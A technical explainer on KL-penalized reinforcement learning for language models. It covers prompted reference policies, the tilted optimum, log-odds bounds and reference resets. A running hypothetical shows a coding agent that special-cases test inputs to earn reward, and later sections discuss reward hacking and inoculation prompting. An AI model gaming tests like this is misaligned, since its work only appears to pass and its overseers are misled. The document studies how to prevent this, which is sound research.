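# How a prompted reference policy limits what reinforcement learning can reach

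## Reference policies, guidance text and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pretraining (the stage at which a model learns to predict text), both to make answers fit what people prefer and to improve mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Many training runs subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from that of another model, called the reference policy. Often the reference is the model as it stood before the run. But a language model's behaviour also depends on the text in its context, so a developer can change which behaviour the penalty favours by placing instructions in the reference's context.

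### The training objective

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A rollout is one prompt with one sampled response. For an agent (a model that calls tools over many steps), a rollout is a complete episode, and the context at each step also contains every tool output so far.

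A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the rollout. It may come from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons between responses, or from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct (a verifiable reward). Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where E is the average over responses sampled from π, and trainers average the whole expression over prompts. The second term is the KL penalty. Its weight β, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts it, prices movement away from the reference: a large β keeps the policy close, and a small β lets reward move it further.

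### What KL divergence measures

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. The divergence of π from π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with the sum running over all responses y. In words: sample a response from the trained policy, work out how many times more likely it is under that policy than under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over many samples. The result is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. People often call it a distance, but it is not one, because the order of the two policies matters.

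Two outcomes are enough to show this. Suppose the reference answers a certain prompt in English 99% of the time and in French 1% of the time, and training moves the policy to an even split. With natural logarithms,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61,

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64.

In the upper line, French has a weight of 50% and is fifty times more likely under the policy than under the reference. In the lower line, French has a weight of only 1%, so the same change has little effect on the sum. The two figures swap if the reference is evenly split and the policy answers in French only 1% of the time. With an evenly split reference, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is only ln 2, about 0.69, even if the policy never answers in French, but it is infinite if the reference never answers in French and the policy occasionally does.

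The penalty in the training objective is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL divergence. It penalises a policy heavily for adding a behaviour that the reference lacks, but fairly lightly for dropping one that the reference has. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, call this direction mode-seeking because it favours policies concentrated where the reference has high probability. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead favours policies that cover everything the reference does.

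The example also shows the effect of β. Suppose a French answer earns a reward of 1 and an English one earns 0. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.01. Moving to the even split raises the expected reward to 0.5. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16, which leaves a total of 0.34. At β = 1 the penalty is 1.61 and the total is −1.11, so the policy scores worse than if it had stayed at the reference, even though the expected reward is still 0.5.

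Nobody can sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate the divergence from the rollouts. Lambert's sample code runs the trained model and the reference over the same generated text and subtracts one log-probability from the other. Not all implementations match the formula. Zhang and colleagues show that GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response against others for the same prompt, omits a correction factor from its KL term when the rollouts come from an older version of the policy. Theorems about the objective therefore describe such runs only approximately.

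### Support and effective support

The infinite penalty above confines the trained policy to the support of the reference, which is the set of outputs to which the reference gives a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, this rules out almost nothing, because neural language models usually give every token, and therefore nearly every response, some positive probability. Zhao adds that the probability of a whole sequence can still be "astronomically small". Even a 1,000-token response whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

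For most purposes, the probability of a behaviour matters more than the probability of a single response. A behaviour such as answering in French covers a vast number of responses, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Effective support is the set of outputs likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples, so it depends on how many samples are drawn. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses is well outside it for a run of ten thousand rollouts but well inside it for a run of a hundred million. Theoretical work sometimes rules out very low probabilities by assumption. For example, *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of web agents, assumes that every available action has a reference probability above some fixed positive minimum. This is reasonable for a short menu of actions but a much stronger assumption for free text.

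### Why trainers use the penalty, and why some have dropped it

One reason is that a model optimized strongly for reward can stop writing sensible text. Lambert's examples are repeated passages, switches of language, floods of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers. The reference policy produces fluent text, so keeping the model close to it preserves fluency.

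The other reason is that rewards are faulty. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are least reliable for responses unlike those in the set. Zhao describes the penalty as a way of keeping the policy in the region where the reward model had data. In experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. With a reward model adjusted to avoid overestimates, the penalty became unnecessary, and some good policies had a large KL divergence from the reference, so distance from the reference is not harmful in itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related objection that the penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward.

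Lambert names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among the reasoning recipes that removed the KL penalty. The reasons Lambert gives are that training runs had become much longer and that automatic checks of correctness are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. *Ring-Zero* (2026), however, reports that the first stage of training a trillion-parameter model kept a penalty for diverging from a frozen reference, even though that stage was meant to amplify reasoning tokens to which the starting model gave very low probabilities.

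Some methods update the reference during training rather than freezing it or omitting it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy, because the KL term came to dominate as training went on and the updates shrank. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) goes further, using whichever checkpoint generated the rollouts as the reference, with no separate frozen model. A moving reference limits how far the policy can shift in each stretch of training, but over many stretches the policy can still end up far from where it started. Any limit derived from the KL penalty is therefore relative to the reference in use at the time. Runs without the penalty have no such limit, though they can still reinforce only what they sample.

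### Instructions in the context of the reference

Guidance text, written g, means instructions, rules, advice or hints in a model's context. A prompted reference policy, π_ref(y | x, g), is a reference policy with such text in its context. The text changes the model's output probabilities, sometimes greatly, but not its weights. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on a safety classification task. It was 30.7% without a specially optimised system prompt and 69.5% with it, so the prompted and unprompted models would be quite different references for a KL penalty. The effect of guidance text on training depends on whether the 

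model being trained or the reference has it in context, and when.

**Shared guidance.** Both the policy and the reference have g in context, so the penalty is KL(π(· | x, g) ‖ π_ref(· | x, g)). This is the default when the guidance is part of the training prompt, because standard code runs both models over the same text. Few developers would describe it as a decision about the reference, but *ReSAIL* (2026) treats it as one. Its agent learns using summaries of earlier experience, and the training penalises drift from a frozen copy of the model while both have the summaries in context. This is meant to preserve the agent's ability to use the summaries, since the updated agent supplies the training signal for the next cycle. The study compares this with an otherwise matched penalty in which neither model has the summaries.

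**Reference-only guidance.** Here the policy works without g, and the penalty is KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x, g)). Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, train agents to maximize task reward minus β times this divergence. Their guidance text comes from a stronger model's successful runs. It is either the tool calls, with or without their arguments, or hints that the trained model writes from those runs. Policy and reference share one set of weights, so the reference shifts during training. This KL term serves a different purpose from the usual penalty towards the base model, which the same researchers had dropped because it can hinder performance. Ye and colleagues use the same divergence with no task reward, and by default they freeze the model that has the guidance. After their training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 83.1%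 on the safety task with no system prompt.

These two arrangements differ as soon as training starts. If the policy begins as a copy of the reference, the penalty is initially zero under shared guidance, and only the reward moves the policy. Under reference-only guidance, the penalty is already positive, and it pulls the policy towards the guided behaviour even where the reward gives no signal.

**Guidance removed after training.** Both models have g in context during training, and the developer then deploys the policy without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a version of this in ordinary fine-tuning, with no KL penalty, using guidance text that asks for the bad behaviour the training data might otherwise instil. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the idea in terms of a reference that the instruction has already made likely to show the behaviour before any training, so the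 update has less to change. It measures the effect as log π₀(y | x, with the instruction) − log π₀(y | x, in a neutral context), where π₀ is the model before training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites the use of inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning and in the training of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that the technique protects only partly against reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways that defeat the purpose of the task.

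Removing the guidance at deployment creates a mismatch that the other arrangements do not have. The objective scores π(· | x, g), but users get responses from π(· | x). Both use the same weights, so training one changes the other, but the formula does not determine by how much.

### A coding agent and its tests

A hypothetical coding agent is asked to repair a function. Its reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. An honest repair passes, but so does code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which is known as special-casing. Both earn the same reward, so the developer adds "Do not special-case the tests" to the prompt.

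Under shared guidance, the line lowers the reference's probability of special-casing, as long as the model tends to follow instructions, so a policy that learns to special-case incurs a larger penalty. Under reference-only guidance, the agent never has the line in context, and only the penalty draws it towards the code an instructed model would write. If the developer removes the line after training, the agent's behavior depends on how far the habits it formed with the line carry over to prompts without it. An inoculation prompt would instead permit special-casing during training, in the hope that the agent does not learn to do it unasked.

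Every version gives the same reward for passing, but the reference probabilities against which the penalty measures departure change. This raises two questions. The first is which behaviours training can reach, given how rarely the instructed reference produces them and how many rollouts the developer can run. The second is which of the reachable behaviours training favours, in this case between an honest repair and a forbidden shortcut that earn equal rewards.

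## The exact optimum and how far reward can lift a rare behaviour

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The optimal policy π* multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β), which is larger for better-rewarded responses, and divides by Z. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. π* is called the tilted distribution because it is the reference tilted towards reward, and we can use its formula to calculate how far reward can lift a rare behaviour.

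### Deriving the tilted distribution

Zhao derives the formula with calculus, setting the derivative of the objective to zero while keeping the probabilities summing to one. Zhang states an identity that gives the same answer and also shows how much worse every other policy scores. Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log Z(x) + β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

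Now put this expression into the objective for an arbitrary policy π:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

= β log Z + β E_π[log(π*/π_ref)] − β E_π[log(π/π_ref)]

= β log Z − β E_π[log(π/π*)]

= β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The reference cancels between the second line and the third, leaving the constant β log Z minus a term that is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimum, its score is β log Z, and any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

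We can check this on the earlier example, where the reference answers in French 1% of the time and French earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, Z is 0.99 + 0.01 · e¹⁰, or about 221, so the optimum answers in French 99.6% of the time and scores 0.54. The even split scored 0.34, and the difference of 0.20 is β times the even split's divergence from the optimum. At β = 1, the optimum answers in French only 2.7% of the time.

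### Where the formula comes from

Exponential reweighting is older than the training of language models. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) used it for robot learning in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. Their method maximises reward under a hard limit on the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the new policy's behaviour and the data already collected. The solution divides how much better each action did than expected by a temperature, then multiplies the action's observed frequency by the exponential of the result. The temperature corresponds to β, but the algorithm calculates it from the limit. In a simulated table-tennis task where the robot chose between strokes, learning that began from a success rate of about 24% could stall at about 39%, while a better starting policy led to as much as 59%.

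*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gave the formula its now most common interpretation, in which the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-reward response, even if the reward were perfect and the search exhaustive. The posterior keeps some probability on every response that had nonzero probability under the prior.

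This reading also separates choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. Training may fail to reach π* because the network cannot represent it exactly or because a finite run stops well short of it. The limits derived below concern the target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading does not explain why, in earlier experiments, expected reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

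### Decisions over several steps

Models choose tokens and actions one at a time, so the optimum also needs a form for single decisions. Let s be everything in context so far and a the next token or action. The soft action value Q*(s, a) is the reward the policy can expect after choosing a and acting optimally from then on, minus the KL penalties it will incur on the way. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines such values for any policy by adding up the later rewards and subtracting β times the divergence at each later step. The soft value of the context itself is

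V*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/β),

and the optimal decision rule, which *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives, is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp[(Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β].

This is the same tilt, with the soft action value in place of the reward. In plain text generation, each token fully determines the next context. If the reward comes only at the end, Q* for a token equals V* for the context it leads to, so the intermediate values cancel when we multiply the token probabilities. This leaves only the factor exp[(r − V*)/β], where V* is the value at the prompt, β log Z, so the token-level and response-level formulas agree. Zhang warns that this depends on using the optimal soft values. Many practical updates instead use the advantages of the policy that collected the data, which measure how much better each action does than that policy's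 average, and these updates generally have a different target.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the tilted form for complete trajectories, each treated as a single object. But when a tool's reply is partly random, the agent can change only its own actions and can't make lucky replies more common. The decision rule above still holds, with Q* averaged over the possible replies.

### Outputs with probability zero

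If π_ref(y | x) is exactly zero, the optimal policy also gives y zero probability for any finite reward, because the formula multiplies π_ref(y | x) by exp(r/β). A policy that gave y positive probability would incur an infinite penalty, which no finite reward could offset. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where every successful response has probability zero under the reference. The optimum is then the reference itself, because every policy with a finite penalty has no chance of success and the reference has zero penalty.

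The result depends on the direction of the divergence. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), gives only a finite penalty for probability placed outside the reference's support. Moving a share q of the probability there, while keeping the proportions among the other outputs the same, gives a divergence of −ln(1 − q). Half of all responses could therefore be ones the reference never gives, with a penalty of only 0.69β.

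The converse also holds. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves that if the reference gives every action a positive probability, so does the optimum. The result is meant to keep a model that learns to write subtle reasoning errors from settling on a single kind of error, but it gives only weak protection. At β = 0.01, if one action earns 1 less reward than another, the optimum divides its odds relative to the other by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so in practice it would never be sampled even though its probability is still positive.

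Probabilities of exactly zero usually come from the software around the network rather than the network itself, for example when a tool is missing from the agent's list of options or when a sampler discards all but the most likely tokens. The reference in Zhang's method includes the sampling settings, so discarded tokens would have a probability of exactly zero. The method's theory sets this problem aside by assuming that the trained policy and the sampler give positive probability to the same set of outputs.

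### How far the log-odds can rise

For everything else, the reference's probability is small but positive, and the formula puts a number on what reward can do. Let A be the set of responses that make up a behaviour, and let p be its probability under the reference. Odds are the ratio p/(1 − p), and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To get the odds of A under π*, divide the tilted probability inside A by the tilted probability outside it. Z cancels, which leaves

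odds of A under π* = [p/(1 − p)] · (average of exp(r/β) inside A) / (average of exp(r/β) outside A),

with both averages taken over the reference's responses. Suppose the lowest possible reward is r_min and the highest is r_min + R. The average inside A is then at most exp((r_min + R)/β), and the average outside is at least exp(r_min/β). Their ratio cannot exceed exp(R/β), so

log-odds of A under π* − log-odds of A under π_ref ≤ R/β.

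By the same argument, no behaviour's log-odds can fall by more than R/β. The log-odds of A rise by the full R/β when every response in A earns the maximum reward and every other response earns the minimum. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the set of successful responses meets this condition, and Matrenok and colleagues obtain a rise of exactly 1/β.

Take a behaviour that the reference shows once in a million responses, and suppose that it alone earns a reward of 1.

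- At β = 1, its odds rise by a factor of e, and its probability becomes about 0.0003%.
- At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the probability is 2.2%.
- At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the probability is 99.8%.

The behaviour reaches even odds at β = 1/ln(999,999), or about 0.072. Halving β squares the factor by which reward multiplies the behaviour's odds, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the behaviour from uncommon to nearly universal.

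A rare behaviour is therefore "unreachable whatever the reward" only if its probability under the reference is exactly zero. At any positive probability and any finite β, a large enough finite reward can make it likely. Bringing this behaviour to even odds at β = 1 takes a reward range of 13.8. To know whether the penalty keeps a behaviour rare, a developer needs its log-odds under the reference and R/β. Guidance text can change the log-odds, but it affects R/β only if the reward depends on the text. If the reward has no upper limit, R is infinite and the bound doesn't limit how likely the behaviour can become.

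*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves for the β that produces a chosen success rate. For a target of 90%, β is 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the base model already succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite, because the policy doesn't need to change. For the one-in-a-million behaviour, β would be about 0.062. The paper concludes that β has no transparent meaning by itself, and that holding it fixed while comparing different base models mixes up two effects. The same problem arises when a developer holds β fixed and changes the instructions in the reference's context, because this also changes the starting probabilities.

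Published settings can make R/β very large. In one experiment, Juneja and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 and a reward that added up a probability of correctness for each reasoning step. For a ten-step solution, that sum can range from 0 to 10, so R/β is 1,000 before any rescaling by the training algorithm. R has to be the range of the reward that the optimiser actually receives, and GRPO, for instance, normally divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. Still, at values anywhere near 1,000, the exact optimum excludes almost nothing with a positive probability. If rare behaviours fail to appear in such runs, the likelier explanation is that training never sampled them.

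A behaviour often stays far below the bound, because its probability at the optimum depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of everything else the reference does. For the coding agent that must repair a function without special-casing the tests, suppose special-casing has a reference probability of one in a million, β is 0.05, and every other attempt fails. The optimum then special-cases 99.8% of the time. But if honest repairs already pass on half of the reference's attempts, they get the same multiplier as special-casing, which then rises only to about two in a million.

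### What the rise costs in KL

The same limit can be expressed as a price. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the reverse KL divergence exactly into three parts. The first depends only on the total probability of a behaviour. The other two measure how much the policy has rearranged responses within that behaviour and outside it. Neither of these can be negative, so the cheapest way to raise a behaviour from p to q is to keep all the relative proportions inside and outside it as they were. The cost is then

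q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Raising the one-in-a-million behaviour to 50% requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least 6.2 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Making it certain requires 13.8 nats, which is ln(1/p), where p is the behaviour's probability under the reference policy. The required divergence grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so extremely rare behaviours need less of it than one might expect.

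| Probability under the reference | Least KL needed to reach 50% (nats) | β at which R = 1 allows 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.218 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.145 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 0.072 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 | 0.048 |
| 10⁻⁴⁶ | 52.3 | 0.0094 |

The last row corresponds roughly to the single 1,000-token response from the earlier discussion of support. The exact optimum can still reach that response at a β of 0.0094, although no run could find it by chance.

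The log-odds bound follows from the KL penalty. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to q is the rise in log-odds from the reference, so increasing q adds a penalty of β times that rise per unit of probability. It also adds at most R in reward per unit. The two are equal at the optimum, so the log-odds rise by at most R/β. *Rate or Fate?* finds the same relation in a model of the training process, where the penalty pulls the log-odds back towards the reference in proportion to how far they have moved. For the one-in-a-million behaviour at β = 0.072, the optimum is at even odds, where the policy gains 0.5 in expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.45, a net gain of only 0.05 over the reference.

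A developer can also use the formula in reverse, starting from a measured divergence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies this reasoning to reward hacking, arguing that closeness to the reference limits how much the probability of a hack can change. The limit depends on the hack's probability under the reference, so it guarantees a low rate of hacking only if both that probability and the divergence are small. A divergence of 1 nat, for example, allows a one-in-a-million behaviour to reach about 9.5%.

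### Objectives that change the bound

R/β is the right exponent for an ordinary expected reward with a KL penalty and nothing else. Many training runs differ from this, some in ways that matter.

One is the use of several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct, and some developers train on it directly. Matrenok and colleagues show that the optimum is still a tilt of the reference, but with β replaced by

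β / [k · (1 − p*)^(k−1)],

where p* is the success rate of the optimum itself. On a problem that the optimum still rarely solves, this is close to β/k, so the log-odds can rise by almost k/β. On a problem that it nearly always solves, the effective penalty becomes very large and the policy has little reason to move. For a success rate of one in a million and β = 0.1, the ordinary objective gives 2.2%. Solving their equation for k = 8 gives about 23%. The reward for each response still runs from 0 to 1, but a success adds more to the objective when the other attempts are likely to fail.

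An entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied, changes the reference term as well. Juneja and colleagues use one, though their proof about positive probabilities considers the KL penalty alone. If the bonus has weight c, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(β/(β+c)) · exp(r(x, y)/(β + c)).

They set both weights to 0.01, which makes the power one half and amounts to taking the square root of every reference probability. In a choice between two actions, one with a probability of one in a million would rise to about one in a thousand before reward had any effect. The bonus also reduces the reward's effect, because the reward is now divided by β + c.

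Powers above one work in the opposite direction. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) analyses optima of this general kind and finds that, when the power is above one, the success rate after training depends on how the reference's wrong answers are distributed, as well as on their total probability. Suppose the reference gives the one correct answer a probability of 20%, and the power is 2. Before any reward is applied, squaring and renormalising cuts the correct answer to about 6% if the other 80% is on a single mistake, but raises it to about 83% if the 80% is spread evenly over eighty mistakes. With an ordinary KL penalty, the power is exactly one, and the distribution of the mistakes doesn't affect the success rate as long as they all earn the same reward.

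When tool outputs are random, the bound still holds for each decision given its context, because the soft action values lie within the range of possible total rewards. However, it can fail for a whole episode. For example, an agent may first learn to take an unusual action that almost always earns a high reward, then learn how to respond on the rare occasions when a tool fails. Each choice can rise by up to R/β in log-odds, so the rare sequence containing both can rise by nearly twice that. When the agent's actions fully determine what happens next, as in plain text generation, the bound holds for the complete response.

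### Resetting the reference

The derivation so far has held the reference fixed. Suppose a developer trains to the exact optimum, makes the result the new reference, and trains again with the same reward and the same β. The first round gives a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The second multiplies that by exp(r/β) once more. After k rounds,

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β).

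This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/k towards the original reference, so the bound on the rise in log-odds becomes kR/β. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million behaviour rises to 2.2% in the first round and 99.8% in the second. At β = 1, it takes fourteen rounds to pass 50%. An output with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero after any number of rounds.

Resetting the reference also reduces the total KL penalty, because each round penalises only movement since the last reset. At β = 0.1, the first round raises the behaviour's probability from one in a million to 2.2%, a KL divergence of 0.2 nats, and the second raises it to 99.8%, a divergence of 3.8 nats. Without the reset, the same overall change would be a divergence of 13.8 nats from the original reference.

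Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same equivalence, provided that every earlier round converged. In practice, rounds usually end sooner, so the policy moves less than the formula implies. How the policy reaches the optimum may also matter. In their experiments, resets led to policies whose expected reward was less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and the reward model was more accurate on those policies' responses. Resets also improved results on a summarisation task. A run with resets is therefore not fully interchangeable with a run at a smaller β, even when the two have the same optimum. In *Scaling Up RL*, each reset also cleared the optimiser's accumulated state, which the algebra does not include.

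The reference can also be reset at every training update. Peters and colleagues give a version of their method that uses the latest policy as the new reference, so each step adds a further change to an action's log-probability. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a similar rule for correct and incorrect answers, in which each update reweights the previous policy and the gains add up in log-odds. Its experiments used no KL loss, so nothing in the objective capped the total gain.

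## How guidance text changes the optimum

When the reference's context includes guidance text g, the tilted distribution is proportional to π_ref(y | x, g) · exp(r/β). The earlier results about log-odds and β still apply, with the prompted reference's probabilities as the starting point. Using the unprompted reference and adding a reward for following the text gives the same optimum, so the text's effect can be compared directly with the task reward's.

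### Guidance as an added reward

The objective with a prompted reference is

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref(· | x, g)).

Inside the divergence, subtracting log π_ref(y | x) and adding it back splits the log ratio in two:

log π(y) − log π_ref(y | x, g) = [log π(y) − log π_ref(y | x)] − log[π_ref(y | x, g) / π_ref(y | x)].

The first bracket averages to the divergence from the unprompted reference, so the objective equals

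E_π[r(x, y) + β log(π_ref(y | x, g) / π_ref(y | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

Prompting the reference is therefore the same as leaving it unprompted and adding a guidance bonus of β log[π_ref(y | x, g) / π_ref(y | x)] to the reward. A response that the guidance text makes ten times more likely gains 2.3β, and one that it makes ten times less likely loses 2.3β. This equivalence is exact, and it holds whether or not the policy has the text in its own context, because π can be any distribution over responses.

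In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this step to distillation, in which one model learns to match another. They show that minimising the reverse KL divergence from the model being copied is the same as reinforcement learning with β = 1 and a log-ratio reward, whichever third model is the reference. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) gives the same identity for single tokens, provided the reference has full support.

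Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, assume that a model with an expert's demonstration in its context already behaves like the optimum for some unstated reward. Solving the tilted formula for that reward gives β times the same log ratio, plus a constant. To test this assumption, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a suitable demonstration for each problem in a tool-use dataset, and its success rate rose from 42% to 100%. They then drop β on the grounds that rescaling a reward does not change the best policy, which is true only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so β has to stay once a task reward is added.

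The optimum now has three factors:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_ref(y | x, g) / π_ref(y | x)] · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The middle factor, which comes from the text, does not contain β, so it stays the same as β falls, while the reward's factor grows without limit. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the reward's factor cancels when they are compared, and the text can determine which is more likely at any β. If the reward favours the behaviour that the text discourages, the text outweighs the reward only while β is large enough.

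### The coding agent at different values of β

In this version of the coding agent example, the rewards favour cheating. An attempt that special-cases the tests passes all of them and earns 1.0, while any other attempt passes half and earns 0.5. The reference policy special-cases on 5% of attempts without guidance and on 0.001% with "Do not special-case the tests" in its context.

The instruction lowers the log-odds of special-casing by 8.57, and the reward raises them by 0.5/β, the most the log-odds bound allows. In units of reward, the instruction gives special-casing a disadvantage of 8.57β, and the tests give it an advantage of 0.5.

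| β | Disadvantage from the instruction | Special-casing at the optimum, no guidance | Special-casing at the optimum, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.57 | 8.0% | 0.0016% |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 89% | 0.15% |
| 0.0584 | 0.50 | 99.6% | 5% |
| 0.0434 | 0.37 | 99.98% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | over 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, the instruction turns an agent that nearly always special-cases into one that almost never does. At β = 0.0584, the effects of the instruction and of training cancel, and the trained agent special-cases as often as the untrained one did with no instruction. Special-casing reaches even odds near β = 0.043. At β = 0.02, the agent does anything else only about once in 720,000 attempts, even though the reference policy follows the same instruction just as reliably. To hold special-casing to even odds at that β, the instruction would have to lower its probability under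 the reference policy to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

Without the instruction, the probability of special-casing reaches 50% at β = 0.17. So an instruction that makes special-casing 5,000 times less frequent lets the developer lower β by a factor of only about four before special-casing becomes that likely.

The result is very different if honest repairs can also earn full reward. Suppose half of the other attempts are honest repairs that earn 1 and the rest earn 0. At β = 0.1, the optimum special-cases about 9.5% of the time without the instruction and 0.002% with it. Lowering β further doesn't change these rates, because special-casing and honest repair earn the same reward.

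An ordinary penalty can't distinguish an honest repair from a hack either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the penalty depends on the policy and the reference but not on which responses are correct. If the tests can't distinguish the two, that information can only enter the objective through the reference, and guidance text is an easy way to put it there.

### Why text leaves no zeros

A language model's last layer gives every next token a finite score. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so every token gets a positive probability. Text in the context can change the scores only by finite amounts. The log ratio is therefore finite for every response, and a large enough finite reward can outweigh it.

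Telling an agent not to use a tool therefore only makes calls to it rarer, and they can become common again at the optimum, whereas removing the tool makes them impossible.

A response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so small shifts can add up. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. But the sum includes everything the guidance text affects, such as tone and layout, so a large total may reflect little change in the behaviour the developer cares about.

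### Giving the guidance its own weight

The bonus shrinks with β because prompting the reference gives it a weight of β. A developer could instead keep the unprompted reference and add the log ratio to the reward with a separate weight, α. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) derives the optimum for this general kind of score, which has an exponent of α/β. Setting α equal to β gives the same optimum as prompting the reference. If α is fixed, the text's multiplier grows along with the reward's as β falls.

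In the first version of the coding example, any α above 0.058 makes the instruction outweigh the reward gap at every β, provided the text affects all responses within each behaviour equally. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the probability of special-casing falls from near certainty to about one in a billion.

However, a larger weight also amplifies any flaws in the text. The KL penalty, in the paper's words, creates "a finite target, not a correct one". Yang and colleagues tested weights above one, and in some settings the resulting model outperformed the models it was copying. But those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, and exaggerating the effect of an instruction may not work as well.

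### Which distribution the penalty constrains

The KL penalty constrains the policy only in the context that training uses, which under shared guidance means it constrains π(· | x, g). At β = 0.1 in the first version of the example, the optimal coding agent special-cases 0.15% of the time when the instruction is in its context. The objective contains no term for π(· | x), which is harmless if the instruction stays in place after deployment.

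If the developer removes the instruction after training, the agent runs on prompts that the training objective didn't cover. A policy with separate parameters for each context would learn nothing about these prompts, so it would still special-case 5% of the time. Training multiplied the odds of special-casing by e⁵ with the instruction present. If that whole change carried over, the rate without the instruction would rise from 5% to 89%, the same as if the developer had never written the instruction. A real network could have a rate between these two figures or outside them. Testing the agent with the instruction in place would show a rate of 0.15% in both cases.

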